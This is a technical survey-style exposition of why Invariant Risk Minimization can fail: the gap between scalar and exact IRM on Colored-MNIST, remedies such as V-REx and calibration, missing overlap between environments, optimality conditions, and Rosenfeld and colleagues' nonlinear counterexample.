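| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Test loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
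| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues report these losses. Their test loss for ERM seems to be an error, since the ERM predictor they give has a loss of 0.30 at $\beta=0.9$, but the methods rank in the same order either way, with scalar IRM doing worse at test than ERM.

Using the spurious bit reduces the scalar IRM predictor's confidence but not its accuracy. Every predictor in the table except the zero predictor takes its sign from the digit, so each labels 90% of examples correctly in every environment. At $\beta=0.9$, the two bits disagree on 82% of examples, and the digit gives the right label for nearly 99% of those. On these examples, the scalar IRM predictor's output has a magnitude of only 0.294, compared with 0.8 for the invariant predictor.

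Kamath and colleagues found a similar predictor using logistic loss instead of squared loss, with $\alpha=0.05$ and training environments at $\beta=0.1$ and $0.2$. It gives its preferred label a probability of 99.3% when the bits agree and 71% when they disagree, while the invariant predictor gives 95% in both cases. With logistic loss, such solutions appear when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077.

### Why the constraint misses it

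The scalar IRM predictor violates the exact constraint, as you can check by computing the average label for the examples where it outputs 0.956 and for those where it outputs 0.294.

| Environment | Average label where $f=0.956$ | Average label where $f=0.294$ | $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, equal to $\mathbb{E}[Yf]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.2$ | 0.946 | 0.385 | 0.698 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 0.929 | 0.500 | 0.665 |
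| $\beta=0.9$ | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.235 |

In all three environments, the output is too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. The scalar constraint multiplies each error by the output and averages over all examples, so the positive and negative contributions cancel. At $\beta=0.2$, the agreeing examples contribute $0.74\times0.956\times0.010$ and the disagreeing examples contribute $-0.26\times0.294\times0.090$, both about 0.007 in size. At $\beta=0.9$ the errors are much larger, but their contributions still cancel.

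The exact constraint requires $\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)\,h(f)]=0$ for every function $h$ of the output, because an unrestricted classifier could otherwise use $h(f)$ to reduce the loss. The scalar constraint imposes this only for $h(f)=f$. Here $h(f)=f^3$ would be enough to expose the problem, because it gives the contribution from the agreeing bits about ten times the weight of the other contribution, so the two no longer cancel.

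*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) traces the flaw to how IRM links the environments. IRM compares each environment with a shared classifier instead of comparing environments directly, and this works only if the quantity used in the comparison is the same in every environment. With an unrestricted classifier, that quantity is the prediction at each feature value, which does not depend on the environment. With a scalar classifier, it is an average over the environment's own distribution of outputs, which can differ between environments. In the last column of the table, for example, the scalar constraint makes $\mathbb{E}[Yf]$ equal $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ within each environment, but their common value is 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in another.

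Using a linear classifier on a representation with many dimensions would not help, because Kamath and colleagues proved that it admits exactly the same predictors as the scalar one. For any $f$ that satisfies the scalar constraint, let the representation output $f$ times a fixed vector. A linear classifier on that representation can only rescale $f$, and the scalar constraint already ensures that rescaling $f$ does not improve it.

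### More environments and larger penalties

Because the constraint is linear in $\beta$, a predictor that satisfies it in two training environments with the same $\alpha$ satisfies it in every environment with that $\alpha$. Kamath and colleagues proved this for both scalar and exact IRM. The misleading predictor therefore has zero penalty in the test environment too, so adding that environment to the training set would not rule it out.

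What extra environments can change is which candidate has the lowest training loss. A predictor that satisfies the constraint has loss $\tfrac12(1-\mathbb{E}[f^2])$, and for the misleading one this works out to

$$\tfrac14\big(1-(a-b)(1-2\beta)\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the misleading predictor's loss is below the invariant predictor's 0.18 whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.288, so adding more environments with $\beta<0.28$ doesn't change which of the two has the lower loss. Since the loss is linear in $\beta$, only the average of $\beta$ over the training environments matters. Among odd predictors, scalar IRM selects the invariant one when this average is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Above that range, it selects the mirror-image solution, with $a=0.294$ and $b=0.956$, which relies on colour in the opposite direction. Allowing predictors that are not odd adds more candidates, so it can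 only narrow the range in which scalar IRM selects the invariant predictor.

The same formula shows that colour need not be a strong cue. The misleading predictor beats the invariant one when

$$1-2\beta>(1-2\alpha)\sqrt{2(1-2\alpha)^2-1}.$$

For $\alpha=0.05$ this means an average $\beta$ below 0.146, and for $\alpha=0.14$, below 0.431. At 0.431, colour predicts the label only a little better than chance, so the dataset might seem safe.

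Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes matters worse. Write the predictor as $f=uX_1+vX_2$, with a digit weight $u$ and a colour weight $v$. ERM gives $u=0.692$ and $v=0.246$. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty differs between the two environments by an amount proportional to

$$v\,(1-1.6\,u),$$

where 1.6 is $2(1-2\alpha)$. To remove the difference, training can either bring the colour weight to zero or bring the digit weight to 0.625. The ERM solution is already close to 0.625, so the penalty lowers the digit weight, and the colour weight rises to 0.331 to make up for part of the lost signal. Kamath and colleagues traced the solution as $\lambda$ increases and found that it moves smoothly from ERM to scalar IRM, relying on colour more and more. In the original Colored-MNIST the corresponding digit weight would be 1, which no odd predictor that meets the constraint can have, so removing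 colour is the only useful way to satisfy it.

The penalty is also very small here. For the ERM predictor, the derivative is about $+0.0013$ in one environment and $-0.0013$ in the other, compared with 0.042 in the original Colored-MNIST. The misleading predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM predictor only when $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 1,900. No value of $\lambda$ makes the invariant predictor the minimizer.

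### What networks do

Kamath and colleagues then trained small fully connected networks on Colored-MNIST images with the same flip probabilities, using the same range of random settings as Arjovsky and colleagues. Each method had 100 runs, which differed in their settings and in the split of the training data. The settings included the network width, the learning rate and, for IRMv1, a penalty weight that starts at 1 and later jumps to a value between 100 and a million.

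The failure was weaker than the population analysis predicts. IRMv1 lost the advantage it had over ERM on the original task, but its test loss was about the same as ERM's rather than higher. Selecting the run with the lowest training objective gave a network about as bad as the zero predictor for both methods.

They pointed to several differences from the two-bit model: a network minimizes estimates from a finite sample, may not read every digit correctly, and may not reach the global minimum. Sampling noise in the penalty may be another reason. Each training environment has about 25,000 images, so the standard error of the measured derivative is about 0.002 for the ERM predictor, larger than the 0.0013 that would need to be detected. The penalty that pulls towards the misleading solution is thus mostly noise.

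The failure became clearer when the experiment resembled the two-bit model more closely. One variant processed the grey image and the colour in separate network branches and combined them in a small final layer. Another swapped the features' roles, making colour invariant and the digit spurious. This swap makes no difference in the two-bit model, but a network can extract colour far more easily than a digit. IRMv1 was most clearly worse than ERM when both changes applied. The failure was harder to see with logistic loss, though it was still clearer when colour was the invariant feature.

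Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on the same failure case, running each method ten times. They compared IRMv1 with V-REx and with two combinations of the penalties. One combination uses fixed weights, and the other, their method PAIR, adjusts them during training.

| Method | Test accuracy, original task | Test accuracy, failing task |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
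| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 86.5% |
| Best possible | 75% | 90% |

IRMv1 was slightly more accurate than ERM here, but both were well below the 90% that the two-bit model predicts, probably because the networks rely on colour when they can't confidently identify the digit. The failure that Kamath and colleagues derived therefore doesn't account for most of the lost accuracy. But V-REx recovered six more points than IRMv1 on the same images, so the choice of penalty did matter.

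### Replacing the scalar classifier

An obvious remedy is to give the classifier more freedom. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, tested IRMv0, which trains the classifier along with the representation and penalizes the gradient with respect to all of the classifier's parameters. With the usual full batch of 50,000 images, IRMv0 reached 65.4% accuracy on Colored-MNIST, compared with 67.1% for IRMv1. With batches of 1,000 images, both reached about 68.3%, as did V-REx. Across seven variants of IRM, the smaller batches raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4% and nearly eliminated the differences between variants. But scalar and exact IRM have the same solution on this original task, so these results cannot show whether IRMv0 closes the gap between the two when their solutions differ. The effect of batch size does suggest caution about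 the experiments of Kamath and colleagues, who also trained on full batches.

A more direct remedy is to check every conditional expectation. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proposes training a predictor to be calibrated in every environment, so that the average label of the examples with a given output equals that output. The scalar IRM predictor fails this test because examples with output 0.294 have an average label of 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a measure based on the same idea, Calibration Loss Over Environments, for choosing between trained models. With continuous outputs, few examples share exactly the same value, so any practical version has to group or smooth them and can miss calibration errors that this averages out.

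*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) proposes a method that lets the user choose a class of test functions $h$, which can be neural networks, and searches for the most predictive set of variables that passes all of the tests. In the two-bit model, this would reject any predictor that uses both bits. However, the method selects among predefined variables and does not learn a representation, which seriously limits its use on images, where no single pixel represents the digit.

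One can also keep the scalar constraint and add a comparison between environments. In the failing case several such comparisons come down to the same pair of numbers, 0.698 and 0.665:

- V-REx compares the losses, which are $\tfrac12(1-\mathbb{E}[f^2])$ for any predictor that meets the constraint.
- *Moment Alignment* (2025) matches the gradients of the loss with respect to the classifier and also its second derivatives. For a scalar classifier and squared loss, the second derivative is $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$.
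- *Domain Generalization* (2022), a survey, reports a proposal to keep the average output for each class the same across environments. By symmetry that average is $\mathbb{E}[Yf]$ for the positive class.

Each of these comparisons rejects the misleading predictor and accepts the invariant one, for which both averages are 0.64 in every environment. Chen and colleagues proved that combining IRMv1 with V-REx leaves only the predictors that satisfy the exact constraint, for every $\alpha$ in the two-bit model. They also tested a regression where the label is $\sin(X_1)+1$ and a second input is irrelevant. IRMv1 and V-REx alone both learned predictors that varied with the second input, while the combination, trained with PAIR, almost eliminated this dependence. However, the compared numbers also differ for a good predictor if the invariant feature becomes more variable or noisier in one environment.

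The loss function also matters. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that if the classifier outputs only a label and the loss counts errors, even the full constraint requires only that the more likely label be the same in every environment. In the original Colored-MNIST, a representation that keeps only colour would pass, because each colour has the same more likely label in both training environments. It would also have a lower training error than a representation that keeps only digit shape, so exact IRM with this loss would choose a predictor that is right 10% of the time at test.

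Wang and colleagues also worked out why reliance on a spurious feature can change non-monotonically as IRM's penalty grows. For a model with one feature of weight $s$, the IRMv1 penalty in environment $e$ is

$$s^2\,(c_e-q_e s)^2,\qquad c_e=\mathbb{E}_e[XY],\quad q_e=\mathbb{E}_e[X^2].$$

The penalty is zero at $s=0$ and also at $s=c_e/q_e$, the weight that best fits environment $e$, so it does not rise steadily with reliance on the spurious feature. In the experiments, this reliance could drop sharply at large $\lambda$ under IRM, whereas Fishr, a method that compares how much gradients vary within each environment, reduced it gradually. The same patterns appeared in small nonlinear networks, but at different penalty strengths.

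A better penalty might not be enough in practice. Lopez-Paz attributed part of the problem to the labels. A single label per example gives only a few bits of supervision, so many mechanisms fit the data whichever penalty one uses.

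## Does solving the exact problem avoid the failure?

Exact IRM rules out the predictor that uses colour and satisfies the scalar constraint, but it can still return a bad predictor, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. This happens when the training environments share no feature values, which leaves nothing to compare, or when several predictors are invariant and the wrong one has the lowest training loss.

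### When the training environments share no feature values

Suppose each image in the original two-bit version of Colored-MNIST also has a mark in its corner, such as a camera's watermark, that differs between the two training environments. If the representation keeps the digit, colour and mark, each of its values occurs in only one environment. A single classifier can then be optimal in both environments by using the mark to apply the best rule for each.

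This predictor satisfies the exact constraint, and no predictor has a lower training loss, so it solves both exact IRM and ERM. Its average training loss is 0.212, compared with 0.375 for the invariant predictor. If test images with $\beta=0.9$ carry the first environment's mark, its loss is 1.18 and it labels 10% of them correctly. The same happens whenever the input reveals the environment, and adding environments does not help if each has its own mark.

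V-REx does not solve the problem either. The predictor's losses in the two environments are 0.161 and 0.264, but a network that reads the mark can make them equal by predicting less confidently in the first environment. Both are then 0.264, still well below 0.375.

What is missing here is overlap between the training environments. Support overlap is a separate requirement, which compares training with test.

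Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset to expose this weakness. Label 1 makes up 90% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. Images with label 1 are mostly green in the first environment and mostly blue in the second, while images with label 0 are mostly red in both. A model can therefore use colour to infer the environment, and the environment to predict the label. A parameter $\rho$ sets how often an image has its typical colour. In the test environment the labels are balanced, and most images with label 1 are red.

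They trained convolutional networks with the IRMv1 penalty, with and without a second penalty that makes the distribution of features, given the label, similar across environments. A feature that encodes the environment increases this second penalty. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | $\rho=0.8$ | $\rho=0.85$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
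| IRMv1 | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Feature matching only | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRMv1 and feature matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Grey images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

IRMv1 lost much of its accuracy but still beat ERM, and the added penalty helped until the spurious correlation became very strong.

Missing overlap is probably not the only cause. Guo and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels and treated digit shape as invariant, but the relation between shape and label must differ between their environments. If each shape predicted its label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, no environment could have more than 75% of one label, and theirs have 90%. Exact IRM would therefore reject shape as well.

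They also tried balancing the labels within each training environment. This did not help, again because there were too few environments rather than because overlap was missing. Balancing makes shape invariant, but it also makes redness invariant, because a red image then has label 0 with the same probability in both environments. At $\rho=0.9$, labelling red images 0 and all others 1 is right 92.5% of the time in both training environments but 20% at test.

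The original Colored-MNIST avoids the overlap problem because its two environments have the same label frequencies and similar colours, so it is hard to tell which environment an image came from. Guo and colleagues suggested that overlap shrinks as representations gain dimensions, which may help explain why IRM does poorly against ERM with larger networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a nonlinear predictor can nearly satisfy the constraint and still fail far from the training data, so a little overlap is not enough.

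### When several predictors are invariant

Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which the training environments reveal exactly which predictors are invariant, and IRM still chooses badly. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and there are two independent features with values $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The first, $X_1$, takes each value with probability ⅓ in every environment. The second, $X_2$, takes the values $-1$ and $1$ with probability $\tfrac13-\theta$ each and $0$ with probability $\tfrac13+2\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$ and identifies the environment. The expected label is

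$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=0.3\,(X_1+X_2)+g_\theta(X_1,X_2).$$

By construction, the function $g_\theta$ averages to zero given either feature alone. In every environment, the expected label is therefore $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, so both predictors are invariant.

The two features together are not invariant, because when both equal 1, the expected label is 0.66 at $\theta=-0.1$ and 0.43 at $\theta=0.2$. Kamath and colleagues checked all 511 non-empty sets of input values by computer and confirmed that no invariant predictor uses both features.

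As before, an invariant predictor $f$ has squared loss $\tfrac12(1-\mathbb{E}[f^2])$, which for $f=0.3X$ is $\tfrac12(1-0.09\,\mathbb{E}[X^2])$. Since $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]=\tfrac23$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_2^2]=\tfrac23-2\theta$, the losses are

$$R(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad R(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta.$$

If every training environment has a negative $\theta$, the second predictor has the lower loss in all of them and IRM selects it. But as $\theta$ approaches ⅓, $X_2$ is almost always 0 and the predictor's loss approaches 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero.

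Adding environments changes which feature IRM picks only if it makes the average $\theta$ positive. With environments at $\theta = -0.15$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the average is still negative, so IRM picks $X_2$, even though the loss of $X_2$ in the second environment, 0.479, is higher than that of $X_1$.

In the example, the predictor $0.3(X_1+X_2)$ violates the exact constraint, but its loss is $0.44+0.09\,\theta$ because the contribution of $g_\theta$ averages out.

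| Predictor | Exact constraint | Loss at $\theta=-0.1$ | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3X_1$ | satisfied | 0.470 | 0.47 |
| $0.3X_2$ | satisfied | 0.461 | 0.50 |
| $0.3(X_1+X_2)$ | violated | 0.431 | 0.47 |
| Always zero | satisfied | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The sum is better than $0.3X_1$ in every environment and has the same worst case. It also satisfies the scalar constraint everywhere. So the exact constraint can exclude a predictor that would have been safe to use.

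### Requiring the joint distribution to be invariant

One remedy is to require the joint distribution of the label and the representation to be the same in every environment. Any predictor built on such a representation has the same loss everywhere, so among these predictors, the one with the lowest training loss also has the lowest worst-case loss. In the example, $X_1$ meets this requirement but $X_2$ does not, because the frequencies of its values differ between environments.

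Kamath and colleagues considered this requirement too strict. If label frequencies differ across environments, no representation meets it, not even a constant one. It can also be too strict when the labels are balanced. Suppose $X_1$ is unavailable and the expected label is $0.3X_2$. That predictor is then the best in every environment, and IRM finds it. But the distribution of any representation that separates the values of $X_2$ changes with $\theta$, so joint invariance allows only the constant predictor.

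Other rules for choosing among invariant features are weaker. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) proposes choosing the feature that retains the least information about the input. In the example, that is again $X_2$, which carries 1.43 bits at $\theta=-0.1$, compared with 1.58 for $X_1$.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, avoided the choice by assuming, as one condition of their theorem, that every invariant feature can be computed from a single common invariant feature. It is then enough to pick the invariant feature that is most informative about the label. The example violates this condition because no invariant feature determines both $X_1$ and $X_2$.

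### When exact IRM is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) proved in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* that exact IRM can minimize the out-of-distribution risk without assuming linear models or Gaussian data. They split the input into an invariant part $u$ and a remainder $v$, fix the distribution of the label given $u$, and allow every environment that has this conditional distribution. They let representations and classifiers be any continuous functions, and define invariance by the label's whole distribution given the representation, not only its mean.

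The proof has three steps.

1. **The best predictor is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid u]$.** For any environment, the family contains another with the same $u$ and labels but with $v$ drawn independently of both. There $v$ is pure noise, so no predictor can beat $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid u]$, whose loss is the same in both environments.
2. **A representation that is invariant across the whole family ignores $v$.** Suppose it distinguishes two inputs with the same $u$ but different remainders, $v'$ and $v''$. The family contains an environment in which $u$ never varies and $v'$ appears exactly when the label falls in some set, and another in which $v'$ and $v''$ are swapped. The same representation value then implies opposite things about the label, so the representation is not invariant.
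3. **IRM finds the best predictor.** If the training environments admit only representations that are invariant across the whole family, IRM is choosing among functions of $u$, and $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid u]$ has the lowest training loss.

Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. The representation must have more dimensions than $u$, which a designer can arrange, and in regression the label must have a continuous density given $u$.

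Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The training values of $u$ must together cover the whole space, which is a strong form of support overlap. Gaussian features satisfy this in principle, but photographs do not show cows of every shape in every pose. Without coverage, the learned function could be arbitrarily wrong in the uncovered region, and the family includes environments that lie entirely inside it. Cross-entropy loss also requires that no value of $u$ fully determine the label, because the second step depends on the label varying while $u$ stays fixed. This excludes tasks in which the invariant features are fully informative.

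The third step relies on the most demanding condition, that every representation invariant in training is also invariant across the whole family. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledged that this condition does not hold in general. They cited sufficient conditions for linear models but left the question open for their own setting.

The corner-mark example violates this condition because the representation that keeps the whole input passes the invariance test in training. The three-valued example also violates it if the possible environments are all those that preserve the relation between $X_1$ and the label, because $X_2$ passes the test in training but not across all of those environments.

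Even the original two-bit Colored-MNIST violates this condition. A representation that records only whether the digit and colour bits agree is invariant across the two training environments, because the expected label is zero in both whether or not the bits agree. But it is not invariant across the whole family, which contains an environment where the bits agree exactly when the label is $+1$. Exact IRM still finds the right predictor, because this representation doesn't help reduce the training loss. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for exact IRM to succeed, since a harmless representation can violate it.

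With a smaller family of environments, it is easier for the training environments to determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family. Kamath and colleagues proved that almost any two environments are enough if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the distributions depend analytically on some parameters (a strong form of smoothness). For continuous inputs, their proof needs infinitely many training environments, and they did not know whether finitely many could be enough. But a smaller family also weakens the first step of Toyota and Fukumizu's proof, because the family may not contain the environment in which $v$ is pure noise. The three-valued example belongs to a family of this kind, and there IRM identifies the invariant predictors but chooses the wrong one.

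### When the best predictor is not invariant

Koyama and Yamaguchi identified the condition that the first step needs, which they called the controllability condition. For every possible environment, there must be a modified version in which the rest of the input gives no information about the label beyond what the invariant feature gives. They illustrated it with a photograph of a dog on grass. If someone could photograph the same dog in the same light against a blank studio screen, a predictor that uses only the animal's appearance is optimal in the worst case. If every photograph the model will ever meet comes from the animals' natural habitats, the background always helps, so ignoring it is a mistake.

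Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, proved a similar result for sets of variables in a causal graph. The most predictive invariant set gives the best worst-case predictor if interventions can be strong enough to remove whatever the excluded variables would add to the prediction.

They also showed how badly invariance can do otherwise. In their example, the label is a fair coin flip, and the two inputs can be thought of as a sensor and a fault flag. The sensor always matches the label when the flag is off and is wrong with probability $p$ when the flag is on. How the flag depends on the label varies between environments.

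No non-empty set of these variables is invariant, and representations that combine their values don't help exact IRM, so it always predicts a probability of ½, with a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses the sensor, and predicts less confidently when the flag is on, has an error of at most $p(1-p)$ in every environment, which is 0.09 for $p=0.1$. The sensor is useful in every environment, so there is no reason to discard it.

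More recent work on linear structure also finds that the benefit of invariance depends on how the data can shift. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) proves that the signal from invariant hidden factors is the best achievable in the worst case, up to a monotone rescaling, when the label's relation to the other factors is unknown and can vary. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) finds that invariance-based methods for linear models lose much of their advantage when the training environments do not reveal every direction in which the test data may shift. These methods fall further short of the best achievable worst-case risk as the shifts grow stronger and more of them are in new directions.

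## What goes wrong when the model is nonlinear?

With linear models, each sufficiently different environment rules out some of the remaining misleading solutions, so enough environments leave only the invariant features. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment's constraint would likewise remove one degree of freedom from a nonlinear network, but they could not formulate the condition under which this holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that this intuition fails by constructing, for any set of training environments, a nonlinear predictor that has almost no penalty and agrees with the optimal invariant predictor on nearly all training data, yet behaves like ERM in environments far enough from the training ones.

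### The construction

The features follow the linear-Gaussian model, in which the $d_s$ spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$ in environment $e$. But the input can now be any one-to-one function of the features. A nonlinear representation can undo any such function.

The construction relies on noise in many dimensions lying at a nearly constant distance from its mean. With 1,000 spurious features, each with variance 1, the squared distance from an example's spurious features to their mean is a sum of 1,000 independent terms that average 1 each. The sum is therefore about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The distance itself is about 32 for nearly every example, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

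Rosenfeld and colleagues put a slightly larger ball around each environment's mean, with radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$, where $\epsilon>1$ sets the margin. With $\epsilon=1.5$, the radius is 38.7. Each environment needs two balls, one at $\mu_e$ for the positive examples and one at $-\mu_e$ for the negative ones. The representation is

$$\varphi(x)=\begin{cases}(z_{inv},\,0) & \text{if } z_{sp}\text{ lies in one of the balls,}\\ (z_{inv},\,z_{sp}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

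A single linear classifier takes the representation's output as input. Its weights on the invariant features are those of the optimal invariant predictor, and its weights on the spurious features minimize the average training loss given those invariant weights. Inside the balls the spurious outputs are zero, so the predictor is the optimal invariant one, while outside the balls it is the ERM predictor.

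### Why the penalty stays near zero

The share of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_s\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

For 1,000 dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$, the bound is $e^{-31.25}$, or about $3\cdot10^{-14}$. It is loose, so the true share is even smaller. Both fall exponentially with the number of spurious features, so the construction is effective only when there are many of them.

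| Spurious features | Typical distance from the mean | Ball radius | Bound $p$ | True share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 73% | 13% |
| 100 | 10 | 12.2 | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 38.7 | $3\cdot10^{-14}$ | below $3\cdot10^{-21}$ |

The penalty in the theorem is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to all of the classifier's weights, which is stricter than the IRMv1 penalty on a single number. For logistic loss, this gradient is the average of the prediction error times the features. Inside the balls, the spurious outputs are zero and contribute nothing. The invariant features contribute nothing there either, because their weights are already optimal and the symmetric placement of the balls means that landing in one reveals nothing about the label. Outside the balls, the error is at most 1, so the spurious part of the penalty is at most

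$$p^2\cdot\mathbb{E}_e\big[\lVert z_{sp}\rVert^2\mid\text{outside}\big].$$

If the spurious means are small, the second factor is about 1,500, and the penalty is at most about $10^{-24}$.

The constructed predictor can even have a lower IRM objective than the invariant one. Its advantage in training loss comes from the examples outside the balls, so that advantage shrinks in proportion to $p$, whereas the penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. Take the two environments from the earlier worked example, with spurious means $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and add 998 spurious features with mean zero. The ERM score is still $2z_{inv}+4z_1+4z_2$, and using it outside the balls lowers the logistic loss there by about 0.3 per example. The invariant predictor has the lower objective here only if $\lambda$ exceeds several billion.

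V-REx has the same problem. Only examples outside the balls can make the constructed predictor's error rate differ between environments, so the variance of these error rates is at most $p^2/4$.

A dataset would need about 40 trillion examples to expect even one outside the balls, so the two predictors have identical outputs, losses and gradients on any dataset of realistic size. No penalty that depends only on the training examples can distinguish them.

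### What happens in a new environment

The theorem covers test environments whose mean is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ from every ball's centre, for some $\delta>0$. The share of test points inside the balls is then at most

$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2},$$

where $E$ is the number of training environments. With 10 environments and $\delta=3$, the required distance is about 134 and $q$ is about 0.05%. On the remaining 99.95% of test points, the constructed predictor is the ERM predictor.

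The failure begins at distances much smaller than 134, which is about four times the typical distance of 32 between a sample and its own mean. The proof overstates the distance needed because it uses a variance for the test points along a single direction that is $d_s$ times the true value. The squared distance from a test point to a training mean averages $D^2+d_s$, where $D$ is the distance between the test mean and that training mean. For $D=30$ this average is 1,900, with a standard deviation of 75, while the squared radius of each ball is 1,500. So roughly one test point in a million, or fewer, lands in any of the 20 balls.

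Shifting each of the 1,000 features by 0.95 standard deviations moves the mean by 30. If the environments' means come from a standard Gaussian, two of them are typically about 45 apart, so even a new environment from the same source as the training ones falls outside the balls. The theorem's bound does not cover this case because $q$ is greater than 1.

Behaving like ERM is harmful only if the spurious correlations reverse. For a positive example in the new environment, the ERM score averages

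$$\frac{2\lVert\mu_{inv}\rVert^2}{\sigma_{inv}^2}+b+\beta_{sp}\cdot\mu_{new},$$

where $b$ is the log-odds of the positive label, $\beta_{sp}$ holds ERM's weights on the spurious features and $\mu_{new}$ is the new mean. Accuracy falls below chance when the last term is negative enough to outweigh the others. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed that $\mu_{new}=-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$, a reversed combination of the training means. They also assumed that in every training environment, ERM's spurious weights capture at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the signal that the best weights for that environment would capture. With all spurious variances equal to 1, the error rate is then at least $F(2c)-q$ whenever

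$$\sum_e\alpha_e\lVert\mu_e\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert\mu_{inv}\rVert^2/\sigma_{inv}^2+|b|/2+c\,s}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ERM score and $F$ is again the normal distribution function. At $c=0$, accuracy is at best chance, plus $q$. At $c=1$, the error rate is at least 97.7%, minus $q$.

In the worked example, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 6. Reversing the first environment, so that its mean is $(-3,-1)$, makes the left side 10, while the right side is 8.75 at $c=1$. The ERM score then averages $-14$ for a positive example, and ERM is correct about 1% of the time. The constructed predictor is still correct 84.1% of the time, because the reversed points land in the ball around $-\mu_1$, where it ignores the spurious features. To make it fail, one also has to move the points out of the balls, for example by giving each of the other 998 features a mean of 0.95. The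 constructed predictor's accuracy then drops to about 1%. The ERM score does not change, because ERM gives those features zero weight.

### Do the environments have to cover everything?

Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that IRM offers no real improvement over ERM in the nonlinear case. If the test environment resembles the training ones, ERM already does reasonably well. If it does not, a solution that looks invariant may still behave like the ERM solution. Ruling this out would take enough training environments to cover the space of possible ones, and with that much coverage, ERM or minimizing the worst training loss would work as well as IRM.

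Covering the space takes too many environments to be practical in high dimensions. Suppose the environments' means come from a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions. A point from a new environment falls in a given ball with probability at most about $10^{-42}$, so covering half of such points would take more than $10^{41}$ environments, while 1,001 are enough in the linear model.

The conclusion that ERM would then do as well holds if the environments include every way the spurious features can relate to the label. In their conference talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues described the condition as covering the space of features, which is not enough for ERM. In the original two-bit Colored-MNIST, every combination of digit and colour occurs in training, yet ERM fails at test and exact IRM does not. The talk's example was a cow with a space background, which a classifier might take for an astronaut.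 If the training photographs of astronauts have similar backgrounds, the cow image falls inside a ball, and the constructed predictor classifies it correctly by the animal's shape. So an invariance penalty can still help when familiar feature values occur with unfamiliar labels.

The theorem also concerns the penalty, not exact IRM. Outside the balls, the relation between features and label differs between environments, so the constructed predictor violates the exact constraint on a tiny share of inputs. The result is therefore consistent with Toyota and Fukumizu's proof that exact IRM can be optimal. But their proof assumes that the learner knows the training distributions exactly, and a learner would not detect the violation from any realistic sample.

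### Existence is not learnability

The theorem proves that a bad predictor exists, but not that training finds it. One could replace the ERM rule outside the balls with any other rule, even one that is always wrong, without changing the training loss or the penalty on a realistic sample. The same construction works against any method that uses only training examples, not just IRM.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) contains a general version of this point for inputs from a countable set. A learner may see infinitely many different inputs and still fail if two candidate rules agree on all of them. If there are finitely many candidate rules and every input has some chance of appearing in training, then for each pair of differing rules, training will eventually include an input on which they disagree. Gaussian features have a positive density everywhere, so the obstacle here is needing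 trillions of examples.

A trained model's behavior outside the balls therefore depends on the type of model and on how training selects among the predictors that fit. Rosenfeld and colleagues listed limits on the representation's complexity as an open question.

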